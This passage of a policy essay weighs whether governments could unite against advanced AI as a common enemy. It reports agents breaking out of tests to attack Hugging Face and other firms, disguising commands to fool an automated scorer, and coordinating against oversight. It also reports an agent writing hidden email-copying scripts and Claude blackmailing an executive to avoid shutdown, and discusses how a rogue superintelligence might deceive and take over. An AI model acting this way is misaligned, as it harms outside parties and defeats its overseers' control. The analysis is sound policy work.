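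The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. In a separate series of intrusions, they took administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced a break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" for the company and for the world.

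The episode meets the first half of the definition of loss of control, because the agents acted against their operators' intentions. Some went ahead after writing that an attack on an outside company was probably out of bounds, while others refused to take part. The episode doesn't show the second half, which is that nobody can correct or stop the systems anymore. OpenAI began shutting down the tests once it understood what was happening.

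Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, nevertheless counts the attack among the "significant loss of control events" that have already happened. That description is defensible under the UN panel's looser definition, because for eleven days OpenAI did not reliably constrain agents whose activities it had failed to notice. Some of the disagreement about how bad the incident was is about what "loss of control" means.

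The agents' efforts to falsify records are harder to interpret. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained commands the agents had disguised as other commands. The examples they saw were small tests and easy to spot. In a shorter summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, since their target was the automated scorer. The same techniques could still mislead a human who relied on those transcripts.

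OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information, although the investigators say they note every removal that was important to their conclusions. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that were often unreliable. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

### Other incidents

In July and August alone, agents from at least three developers got out of test environments and into outside systems. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five cases in disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September, after finding that it had mistakenly connected its models to the internet during security tests.

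In October, agents in an experiment run by Trajectory Labs, a research company, attacked the website of Epoch AI, which maintains a well-known set of mathematics problems. Trajectory Labs identified the agents as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* notes that Epoch AI could not confirm which model was involved. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that an agent took customer records from WorkOS, a software company, in the same month. That account relies on a researcher who came forward to say the agent was theirs.

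| Test | What the agents did | What people had set up or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system and read a user's personal information, after failing to abort | The test had internet access by mistake |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Downloaded data and deleted records at a real business | Same mistake, and the business had a name like that of the fictional target |
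| Anthropic, internal model | Compromised unrelated accounts, then backed off | Same mistake |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious software package, which real systems installed | Same mistake |
| Trajectory Labs, reportedly Gemini 4 Argon | About 40 agents looked for administrator passwords, posed as staff and went around blocks | An impossible task and repeated orders never to give up |
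| WorkOS | Left its sandbox and copied customer records in bulk | A tool designed for hacking tests, and four security gaps at WorkOS |

The right-hand column gives the main reason for caution about these cases. Most of the agents were doing a version of what their testers had asked, but in the wrong place. The Opus 4.7 case looks more like mistaken identity than rebellion. The Trajectory Labs agents are more troubling because, when the researchers moved them to a copy of the website, some realised it was a copy, found the real server's address and went back to it.

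Cross reports that in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. That rate would be intolerable in a product used by millions, but the tests were designed to tempt agents, so it may not carry over to ordinary use.

Nobody has a reliable count of incidents in the wider world. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from a previous peak of 10.5 in March. Manifold Security, which sells AI security, lists only 59 between July 2025 and September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The two organisations are clearly counting different things. Reports could also be rising because agents are more widely used or more closely watched.

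### A preview, or ordinary failures?

One can read all this as a series of security mistakes. The agents at OpenAI had impossible tasks, a shared software store and fewer safeguards than the company's public products. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses gaps in the company's monitoring and governance. Fortune (2026) reports that an employee who helped write Hugging Face's account said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

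OpenAI's figures give this reading some support. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The company says its current monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That claim deserves some caution, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after it knew what to look for.

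The incidents can also be read as an early, mild form of what more capable systems will do. Nobody told the agents to form a group, divide up the work or attack another company. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded some complicated forms of cheating. Its security team wiped the first message board in early July, and the agents had built a new one by 8 July. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon.

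On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts, after a reset of its working memory, that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. The incident doesn't fit the pattern of a hacking test gone wrong. OpenAI suspects the behaviour was a side effect of training meant to make models resist malicious instructions, but it isn't sure. If so, an attempt to make a model safer produced a new kind of bad behaviour.

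Optimists and pessimists can accept nearly all of these facts, but they disagree about whether safeguards will improve as quickly as the models do. If incidents occurred even when agents had solvable tasks and every safeguard was running, the pessimists would have much stronger evidence. A long period without such incidents would favour the optimists.

Outsiders may struggle to tell what is happening. In Manifold's list of incidents, companies took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident and fully explained the root cause in 24% of cases. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether training caused a model's behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work.

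### The sceptics' case

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case against expecting a sudden catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, so their use of "normal" includes technologies with large effects. They argue that a technology changes the world only as fast as people and organisations adopt it, which usually takes decades and is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A model can therefore do much better in tests without an equally large change in its effects on the world.

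They also distinguish capability from power. However clever a system is, it needs access to money, machines or authority to do great harm, and they expect companies to withhold that access until the system has proved reliable in less important work. They rely heavily on audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limits on access, which engineers already use to keep unreliable components from causing damage. They would make society better at absorbing attacks and accidents rather than restrict who may have powerful AI.

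In an earlier essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor object to figures like those in the surveys. There are no past cases of human extinction from which to calculate a rate, and no accepted theory from which to derive one. The figures therefore rest on personal judgement, and averaging many people's judgements doesn't make them reliable. This is a good argument against treating 10% as a measured risk. But it does not show that the real risk is small, and governments often have to act on judgement, as when they prepare for a war that may never come.

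The Hugging Face attack partly supports their view of control, since the measures they recommend would probably have prevented it. But OpenAI had monitoring software and did not run it on these tests, which counts against expecting companies to adopt such controls without being forced. The agents also got into Hugging Face by finding exposed passwords and unknown software flaws, not because anyone had given them access after they proved reliable.

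Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that they learn mainly from text, lack a working model of the physical world and plan poorly. He also rejects the idea that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, and expects engineers to set the goals and guardrails of future systems.

The agents in July had a reason to seek passwords and access even without a wish to dominate, because both were useful for passing a test. If LeCun is right about language models, superintelligence may be further away, which would push back t_late. But he wants to develop a better kind of AI himself, and his argument doesn't establish how long the delay would be or whether his guardrails would hold.

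Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that making language models bigger won't make them reliable enough to reach human-level intelligence. He still signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He worries about what unreliable systems will do once people depend on them. Someone can therefore doubt that superintelligence is near and still want governments to restrain AI companies, though probably not through a decades-long halt.

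### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by experts from many countries, chaired by Bengio, describes governments as facing an "evidence dilemma". They may impose measures that prove unnecessary if they act early, or act too late if they wait for stronger evidence.

OpenAI faced a small version of this choice before the attack. An internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. If OpenAI had stopped it, it would have lost some time over what might have been something harmless, but it might also have understood the problem before its agents reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before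 Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several missed chances, but the signs are easier to recognize now than they were in June.

Both mistakes would have far more serious consequences for governments. Scher and colleagues would rather risk acting early, while Narayanan and Kapoor favour steps that would be useful whoever turns out to be right, such as better monitoring and research that reduces the uncertainty. Those steps are much easier to defend on present evidence than a halt, but they won't be enough if MIRI is right about the danger.

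## Can AI be seen as an outside enemy?

Governments that accept the danger from advanced AI may still disagree about whom to blame for it. The wartime coalitions had little trouble agreeing on this, because the Persian and German armies came from outside the states that combined against them. A superintelligence would be alien to every government because it isn't human, but it would also come from a company in one of the states that would have to join the coalition. MIRI's comparison works only if governments care more that the superintelligence isn't human than about which country it came from.

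### Why AI makes a poor enemy

The attack on Hugging Face involved no foreign power, since the agents' developer, OpenAI, and their main target were both American companies. A government that wanted to retaliate would have had to start with OpenAI, whose products its own agencies use.

AI also makes a great deal of money for the countries that would have to oppose it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expects AI to earn trillions of dollars a year and calls it "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will struggle to restrain it at all. Armies want AI too, and the Pentagon's budget request for it grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Persia was more clearly an outside enemy, because although some Greeks took Persian money, Athens did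 not rely on Xerxes's army for its own growth and defence.

Joint action against AI would be closer to regulating an industry than to fighting an invading army. There is no territory to retake, and anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them over a network. Each member of a coalition would have to close or inspect facilities on its own soil, at the expense of its own companies and workers.

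The most dangerous system may also come from the state that leads the coalition. President Trump says the United States is ahead of China in AI. If he is right, the first system to escape control could well be American, and Washington would be asking other states for help against something its own companies had made.

### How a rival state takes AI's place

American officials already have a more familiar opponent in China, which looks more threatening than AI by Walt's four factors. Many people in Washington think about AI mainly as something China might get first. Allison (2024), a political scientist who studies rivalry between great powers, describes the American national security community as virtually unanimous that the United States must keep its lead in AI. He quotes Henry Kissinger's claim that no great power has ever given up a technology that it feared a competitor might use against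 its survival.

Kissinger was exaggerating, since the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, when he was national security adviser. But American officials thought those weapons had limited military value, and the Soviet Union later built up a large secret programme, so the exception is not very encouraging.

Companies have helped to make China the enemy. Transformer traces the habit to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement, "America Must Win the AI War." Scale AI and Palantir, another firm that warned of Chinese AI, also won large defence contracts. The Star's opinion piece *Competition alone won't secure the future of AI* (2026) complains that Palantir's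 chief executive, Alex Karp, sees the enemy as China, not the existential risks of AI. Some of these people surely believe the argument, but it works in Washington either way. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer about officials there: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

Fear of AI itself can strengthen this reasoning. Under President Biden, some officials came to think that human-level AI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. They concluded that China must not get there first. The more powerful a government expects AI to be, the worse it looks to come second. Trump's version of this view is "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, the commentator Leavy (2026) replied with an article whose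 title called the plan "a gift to China".

The Covid-19 pandemic offers a rough test of whether a non-human threat brings rivals together. In March 2020 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called the virus a common enemy. The same month, Trump called it the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that American soldiers had brought it to Wuhan. The Pew Research Center reported in *Americans Fault China for Its Role in the Spread of COVID-19* (2020) that the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China rose from 66% in March to 73% by July. Americans had a country to blame because the virus had first appeared in China, and a failure of AI control would also start in a country that others could blame.

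Even if two governments agreed about AI, they would have dealt with only part of the problem. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and another between the two superpowers. An executive's reason for hurrying may be a competitor in the same city.

### The "country of geniuses"

MIRI based its picture of AI as a hostile foreign power on an image that Amodei had first used hopefully. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he imagined an AI model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asked how fast it could cure diseases and end poverty.

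Amodei already wrote about foreign adversaries in that essay. He proposed an "entente strategy", in which democracies would secure the lead in powerful AI, use it for military superiority and deny chips to their adversaries. They would share the benefits with countries that supported them. The coalition's opponent was a group of authoritarian states, and AI was one of the coalition's weapons.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) compared advanced AI to a new country that could itself be a threat. He asked readers to suppose that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. In the fuller version that Gizmodo quotes, the reader is a national security adviser, and the country's people think ten times as fast as anyone else. The adviser would have to worry about what the country might do on its own,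 and about people who might use it to cause destruction or seize power. Amodei thought the adviser's report would probably call it the "single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century, possibly ever". MIRI had presented AI in the same way two months earlier.

By June, the country of geniuses in Amodei's writing had become an army that every government would want to own, rather than an outside enemy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagined a country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on drones and 10 million on weapons research. He wrote that a nation with such a country, facing a rival three years behind, might be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. He again proposed a coalition of democracies, which would share chips among themselves, keep them from adversaries and defend one another against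 adversaries' AI. He hoped that the whole world would eventually join.

These uses are compatible, because powerful AI could be dangerous whether it obeyed the wrong people or nobody. But MIRI's argument depends on the second danger being greater, because if the AI obeyed its owner, the enemy would be the owner rather than the AI.

After the Hugging Face attack, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) put more weight on the threat from AI that obeys nobody. Amodei described OpenAI's agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. He called for slowing progress in AI capabilities, but not halting it. He argued that governments would have to seek agreement with authoritarian states as well as with each other, but that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allowed.

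In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming, when he turns to China, that the same AI will be an obedient tool. Amodei is more careful than this in the passage Bauschard quotes, where he writes that Chinese projects will face the alignment risks, and that even if they avoid them, China could dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard makes a stronger point when he asks why anyone should expect the United States to control an AI powerful enough to overwhelm every other source of national strength. He adds that a large American lead might make Beijing think its time to act is running out and tempt it to move first, for example against Taiwan.

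The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports export controls on chips but objects to Amodei's tone. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he doubts that "an aggressively adversarial framing" will lead to good outcomes. Beijing's response in September gives him some support. According to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi*, a foreign ministry spokesman criticised fearmongering and confrontation, and the state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a veiled appeal to contain China. The Chinese government evidently does see American AI as an outside enemy. Shortly before that response, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article that named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new threats and claimed that China's enemies were using them as weapons.

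### Alien invaders and other common foes

President Reagan liked to imagine the United States and the Soviet Union facing an enemy from another planet. On 4 December 1985 he told students at a Maryland high school that, at their recent meeting in Geneva, he had told the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, how much easier their work would be if another species threatened the Earth. "We'd forget all of the little local differences", he said in the speech, which the Concord Monitor reprints. Gorbachev later recalled that Reagan had asked whether the Soviet Union would help if someone from outer space attacked the United States. Gorbachev said it would, and Reagan promised the same, according to Mainichi Shimbun's *What Would You Do If the United States Were Suddenly Attacked* (2021).

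Reagan took the idea to the UN General Assembly in September 1987, but this time he asked whether an alien force was already present, by which he said he meant war. The astronomer Carl Sagan made a similar argument in "The Common Enemy", an essay for American and Soviet magazines. According to Mainichi Shimbun, he argued that people did not need alien invaders because they had created enough dangers themselves, such as the nuclear arms race and global warming.

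Sagan's point fits AI better than Reagan's imagined alien invasion does, because states and companies build AI, sell it and hope to command it, as they did with nuclear weapons. But AI also resembles the invaders in a way that a warhead does not. If MIRI is right, a superintelligence could have its own aims and pursue them against everyone, including its makers.

Thomas Friedman, a New York Times columnist, argues that the United States and China now face a different common foe in spreading disorder, above all from small groups with powerful AI. He made the case in May 2026, before Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, in a column reprinted in the Oman Observer as *US, China have a common foe. It’s not the USSR* (2026). He recalled that Nixon and Mao had overcome decades of hostility in 1972 because both feared the Soviet Union. Today, he warned, two men in a cave with a laptop, the latest models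 and a satellite link could attack any society's infrastructure. Another of his columns, *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, predicts that AI will force the two powers to compete fiercely and to cooperate more deeply than ever.

Friedman's enemy is easier to oppose than MIRI's. Criminals and terrorists intend harm, and neither government gains much by protecting them. But his remedy is another form of nonproliferation rather than a halt. He also wants the two powers to manage a "new AI species", which is closer to MIRI's concern, but his argument for urgency rests mostly on criminals and terrorists.

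| Threat | Does it come from outside the coalition? | Does it act with a purpose? | Who might want it to grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian army | Yes | Yes | Cities that hoped for Persian favour |
| Reagan's alien invaders | Yes | Presumably | Nobody obvious |
| Friedman's small groups with AI | Mostly | Yes | Few governments |
| A rival's obedient AI | No, the rival would have to be a member | It serves its owner's purposes | The rival |
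| AI that nobody controls | No, a member's own company may have built it | It could appear to | Governments and investors, until they lose control |

### Turning a danger into a question of survival

In international relations, securitisation is the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a threat to survival. *Security* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out the theory. Someone with authority declares that something valuable, usually the state, faces a threat to its existence. If the audience accepts the claim, the government can take emergency measures that people would not tolerate in ordinary politics. Amodei's imaginary report to a head of state is an attempt to start this process.

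Anyone who calls for emergency measures has to say whose survival is at risk. In *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), Nathan Sears studied why great powers have so often failed to treat threats to all humanity as emergencies, and he gave much of the blame to their rivalry. Leaders who distrust each other tend to ask what a danger means for their own state's security rather than for humanity's survival.

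The atomic bomb shows how this happens. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control and to give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Both knew the bomb was dangerous, but they distrusted each other, and each reasonably feared being left weaker. Within a few years both had nuclear arsenals.

This is a problem for MIRI's hope that the threat will become clearer. A frightening demonstration of AI could convince both governments that their survival is at stake, and each could respond with a crash programme to build advanced AI first. Under the timing condition, t_clear is not reached until both governments see that the danger comes from the technology, whoever owns it.

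Daniel Deudney raised a related problem in 1990, in *The Case Against Linking Environmental Degradation and National Security*. Some environmentalists hoped to inspire the urgency that people feel in wartime. Deudney replied that this urgency depends on a hostile "them", whereas pollution is mostly an unintended result of ordinary life, and the people who cause it are often its victims. He also warned that appeals to national security might strengthen the nationalism that gets in the way of global cooperation. That warning applies directly to AI, but his point about the lack of an enemy applies less well, because AI systems, unlike pollution, can disguise their commands and send messages to each other.

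In *If only gay sex caused global warming*, a 2006 essay for the Los Angeles Times, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert explained why such a difference might matter. He argued that people react most strongly to threats that seem intentional, offend their moral feelings, look imminent or arrive suddenly. Americans worried more about anthrax, which killed almost nobody, than about influenza, because someone had sent the anthrax on purpose. Climate change has none of these four features, but AI fits the description better. In a test that Anthropic disclosed, Claude tried to blackmail an executive over a supposed affair to avoid being shut down, which looks intentional and certainly offends moral feelings.

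The public reaction to Hugging Face fits Gilbert's account. In *ModelTalk*, a ChinaTalk podcast discussion from September 2026, the writer Jasmine Sun described how fear of "misaligned agent swarms" had merged with an existing dislike of data centres and AI companies. People with little in common politically, such as Bernie Sanders and Tucker Carlson, took up the issue. The anger about data centres came first, so nobody can say how much the agents' apparent purpose added to the reaction.

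Describing AI as an enemy can also mislead. "Fanatically devoted collective" is a fair description of the way many of OpenAI's agents coordinated, but it suggests a hatred of outsiders, when their behaviour seems to have been aimed mostly at fooling an automated scorer. If governments united against AI because they thought it was malevolent, and the next incident turned out to be a clumsy accident, sceptics could easily dismiss the threat.

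### Two experiments

Psychologists have studied on a small scale what makes hostile groups cooperate. The best-known experiment took place in 1954 at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma, where Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues ran a summer camp for 22 boys aged about eleven. They divided the boys into two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, and kept them apart for about a week. The researchers then had the groups compete for prizes in a tournament. The boys insulted each other, burned flags and raided cabins. Bringing the groups together for meals and films didn't reduce the hostility, and the boys sometimes threw food.

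The researchers next arranged problems that neither group could solve alone. The camp's water supply failed, and all the boys searched for the fault. They pooled their money to hire a film. When a truck carrying food wouldn't start, both groups pulled it with the rope from their tug-of-war. The hostility faded gradually over several tasks. At the end of the tournament, 6.4% of the Rattlers' choices of friends were Eagles, and this rose to 36.4% by the end of the camp. The share of the Eagles' choices who were Rattlers rose from 7.5% to 23.2%.

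Sherif had tried a common enemy at an earlier camp, in 1949, when he had rival groups form a joint softball team to play outsiders. The groups got along better for a while, but he thought this method only replaced a small conflict with a larger one, and he left it out in 1954. The staff still blamed the 1954 water failure on outside vandals, but the boys' task was to get the water running again.

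The study is weak evidence about states. It involved only 22 boys, and the adults running it wanted to see a conflict and then a reconciliation. Gina Perry's *The Lost Boys* (2018) describes a 1953 attempt that Sherif abandoned after the boys began to suspect the staff of stirring up trouble. The staff at Robbers Cave also made sure that neither group could solve the problems alone. The United States and China have nobody above them to do that, and either may believe that it can solve the AI problem alone by winning the race.

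Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray tested something closer to Reagan's idea in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020). They ran six studies with 3,312 participants. In the first, people who were more anxious about robot workers were less anxious about human groups other than their own. In later studies, participants who were prompted to think about the rise of robots were more willing to accept members of other groups as leaders or relatives. In one simulation, participants divided wages more equally among people of different races when the imaginary society included robots. The last two studies suggested that thinking about robots reduced prejudice by making people more aware of what all humans share.

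Marija Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz found nearly the opposite in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (2020). People who saw automation as a greater threat to jobs also tended to view immigrants more negatively. Both results could be right. Robots may make humans seem alike when people think about what robots are, but make other humans seem like competitors when people think about scarce work. Jackson and his colleagues accept that automation may sometimes worsen tensions between groups.

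Neither set of studies measured whether Americans who grow more afraid of AI become more willing to make sacrifices alongside China. An experiment could test the coalition argument directly by giving Americans and Chinese people the same account of an AI incident and varying only the nationality of the company responsible. If support for a joint halt fell sharply whenever the company was foreign, that would mean people saw the other state, rather than AI, as the outside enemy.

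### Does a coalition need an enemy?

States have cooperated against dangers that no enemy caused, as when they agreed to protect the ozone layer. Reagan and Gorbachev also cooperated without an alien threat. In December 1987, less than three months after the UN speech, they signed a treaty that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles.

A simple model helps to show when two rivals might stop without an outside enemy. Suppose each can race to build superintelligence or hold back. If anyone builds it, there is a probability p that nobody can control it and both states suffer a loss C. Otherwise the builder gains W. If a state knows that its rival has stopped, it benefits from racing only when

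(1 − p)W > pC, or p < W / (W + C).

If the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10% chance of catastrophe. Below it, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both would have a constant reason to cheat on a halt agreement. Above it, each prefers to stop as long as the other stops too. A leader who thinks extinction is thousands of times as bad as winning is good would want to stop at a much lower probability.

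Fear alone is not enough to make rival states stop. If one state's rival carries on, catastrophe is about as likely whether or not that state stops, and racing gives it some chance of winning. Two governments that are both above the threshold can therefore keep racing because each doubts the other will stop, unless they have common knowledge of the danger and a way to verify a halt.

The model leaves out domestic politics, where an enemy most helps governments persuade people to make sacrifices. Voters accept conscription and rationing when an army is coming, but they are less willing to give up economic growth, stock market gains and perhaps new medicines for decades because of a technology that a domestic company built and most of them find helpful. A government could probably win support for a short pause after a serious accident, but Deudney's argument suggests that the public's willingness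 to sacrifice as in wartime would not last much longer without someone to fight.

After Sherif's boys found the fault in the water supply, they went back to trading insults, and it took several more joint problems before most of them got along. Washington and Beijing might likewise do better to start with limited projects that both already want, such as keeping dangerous models away from Friedman's men in the cave or investigating accidents together. These projects could build some trust and shorten t_act, but they would not by themselves persuade either government that its own AI is the danger.

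## Could a coalition defeat this threat?

Even if Washington and Beijing came to see advanced AI as a common danger, they would want some reason to think joint action could succeed. A coalition has a fair chance of stopping people from building superintelligence, at least for some years, but it would probably lose to a superintelligence that already existed.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues nearly settles the second point by defining a superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A system that a coalition could reliably beat would not meet that definition, though a weaker rogue system that could do terrible damage but not win would still be worth fighting.

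### If a superintelligence already exists

A system that plans much better than its opponents would avoid open conflict until it expected to win. Until then, it could behave well, copy itself to other data centres and make itself useful. When it acted, it might use methods nobody had prepared for. Scher and colleagues suggest advanced nanotechnology and new kinds of psychological manipulation. They add that some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, are much cheaper to carry out than to defend against.

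One reply is that the AI would depend on equipment that people make and run. By one estimate, an H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, draws about as much power as an average American home, and a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. AI chips typically last only a few years. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. An AI that killed the people who make and run this equipment would soon lose its hardware.

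But this dependence mostly gives the AI a reason to keep people working for it. It could pay them, deceive them or wait until robots could replace them. Humans could cut the power only if they knew they were in a conflict, and they would have to switch off machines that their own economies needed.

If several developers had AIs of similar strength, humans might be able to use some of them against one that had escaped. That would work only if the defending AIs were trustworthy, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. The AIs might also make a deal with each other at humanity's expense. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated in a test that was supposed to keep them apart, but they all came from one developer, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how rival companies' AIs would behave.

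In a paper for the American research organisation RAND, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three emergency measures. Governments could destroy electronics with a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, shut down the internet worldwide, or release a specialised AI to fight the rogue one. The first two would also cripple hospitals, banks and the coalition's own communications.

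Governments might not agree on what was attacking them. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants playing the US president's senior security advisers faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they needed to establish who or what was responsible, because the answer would shape the international response. In a real attack, the United States and China might spend the first days suspecting each other.

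Some people hope to make infrastructure tough enough to survive such attacks. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences able to stop a superintelligence would also protect against a terrorist or a government that controlled one. These defences would be very valuable if they worked, but Scher and colleagues expect attackers to be ahead at least some of the time.

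### Could humans make a deal instead?

Most conflicts end in a bargain, since fighting destroys things both sides want. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this idea, known as the bargaining model of war, to humans and AI.

Suppose sides A and B dispute resources worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a share d of the resources. A expects p(1 − d) from fighting and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, so peace leaves an extra d for them to divide. If p is 50% and d is 20%, each side expects 0.4 from war, and any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is at least as good as war for both.

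Goldstein thinks this logic could easily fail. If each side believed it had an 80% chance of winning the same war, each would expect 0.64 from fighting, and no division could give both that much. Such disagreement is likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there are no earlier wars with AI to learn from. Some people may also assume that machines will always obey.

Trust would be another difficulty. An AI that is growing stronger can demand better terms later, so humans would have a reason to attack while they still could, and the AI would have a reason to strike first. Even a deal over an off-switch would be hard to agree on, because it would change the balance of power. Human enemies can limit a war by agreeing to spare each other's cities, but this might be difficult with an AI, which may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return.

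Goldstein restricts his argument to AIs with roughly human-level power. He compares much stronger systems to people who step on ant-hills. An AI with a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of the resources could expect to get about 98% of them by fighting, so humans could get at most about 2% from a deal. They would have no way to make the AI keep its word. One of his remedies is to cap improvements in AI capabilities, which means restraining the people who build AI.

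### How the agreement would stop the builders

The draft treaty limits the computation used to train a model, as a stand-in for the model's capabilities. It measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform.

| Size of the training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Anyone may go ahead without approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers submit their code and data, use only approved methods, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
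| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, though officials may allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

The 10^24 limit is lower than what some developers already use. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 and counted between 50 and 100 models above the limit in mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so the treaty would let people keep using them but forbid large modifications.

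The treaty also covers hardware. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Companies could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check what the chips were doing. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training a model needs much faster connections than running a finished one.

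Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. New chips would be fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. The most important factories are in Taiwan, whose status Beijing disputes, so Scher and colleagues suggest a separate arrangement like the one that already lets nuclear inspectors work there.

Some research would have to stop too. The draft restricts work that would make general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, let developers spread training across unmonitored sites, or improve AI chips. It does not restrict narrower work such as drug discovery. By one estimate, the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

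Enforcement would begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate if the action was proportionate. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. These threats would work much better against a small country than against the two leading countries, since neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war.

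### How long would the limits work?

A fixed limit on computation becomes weaker as developers learn to do more with the same amount. Anson Ho and co-authors (2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability fell about threefold each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites similar figures, including Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year.

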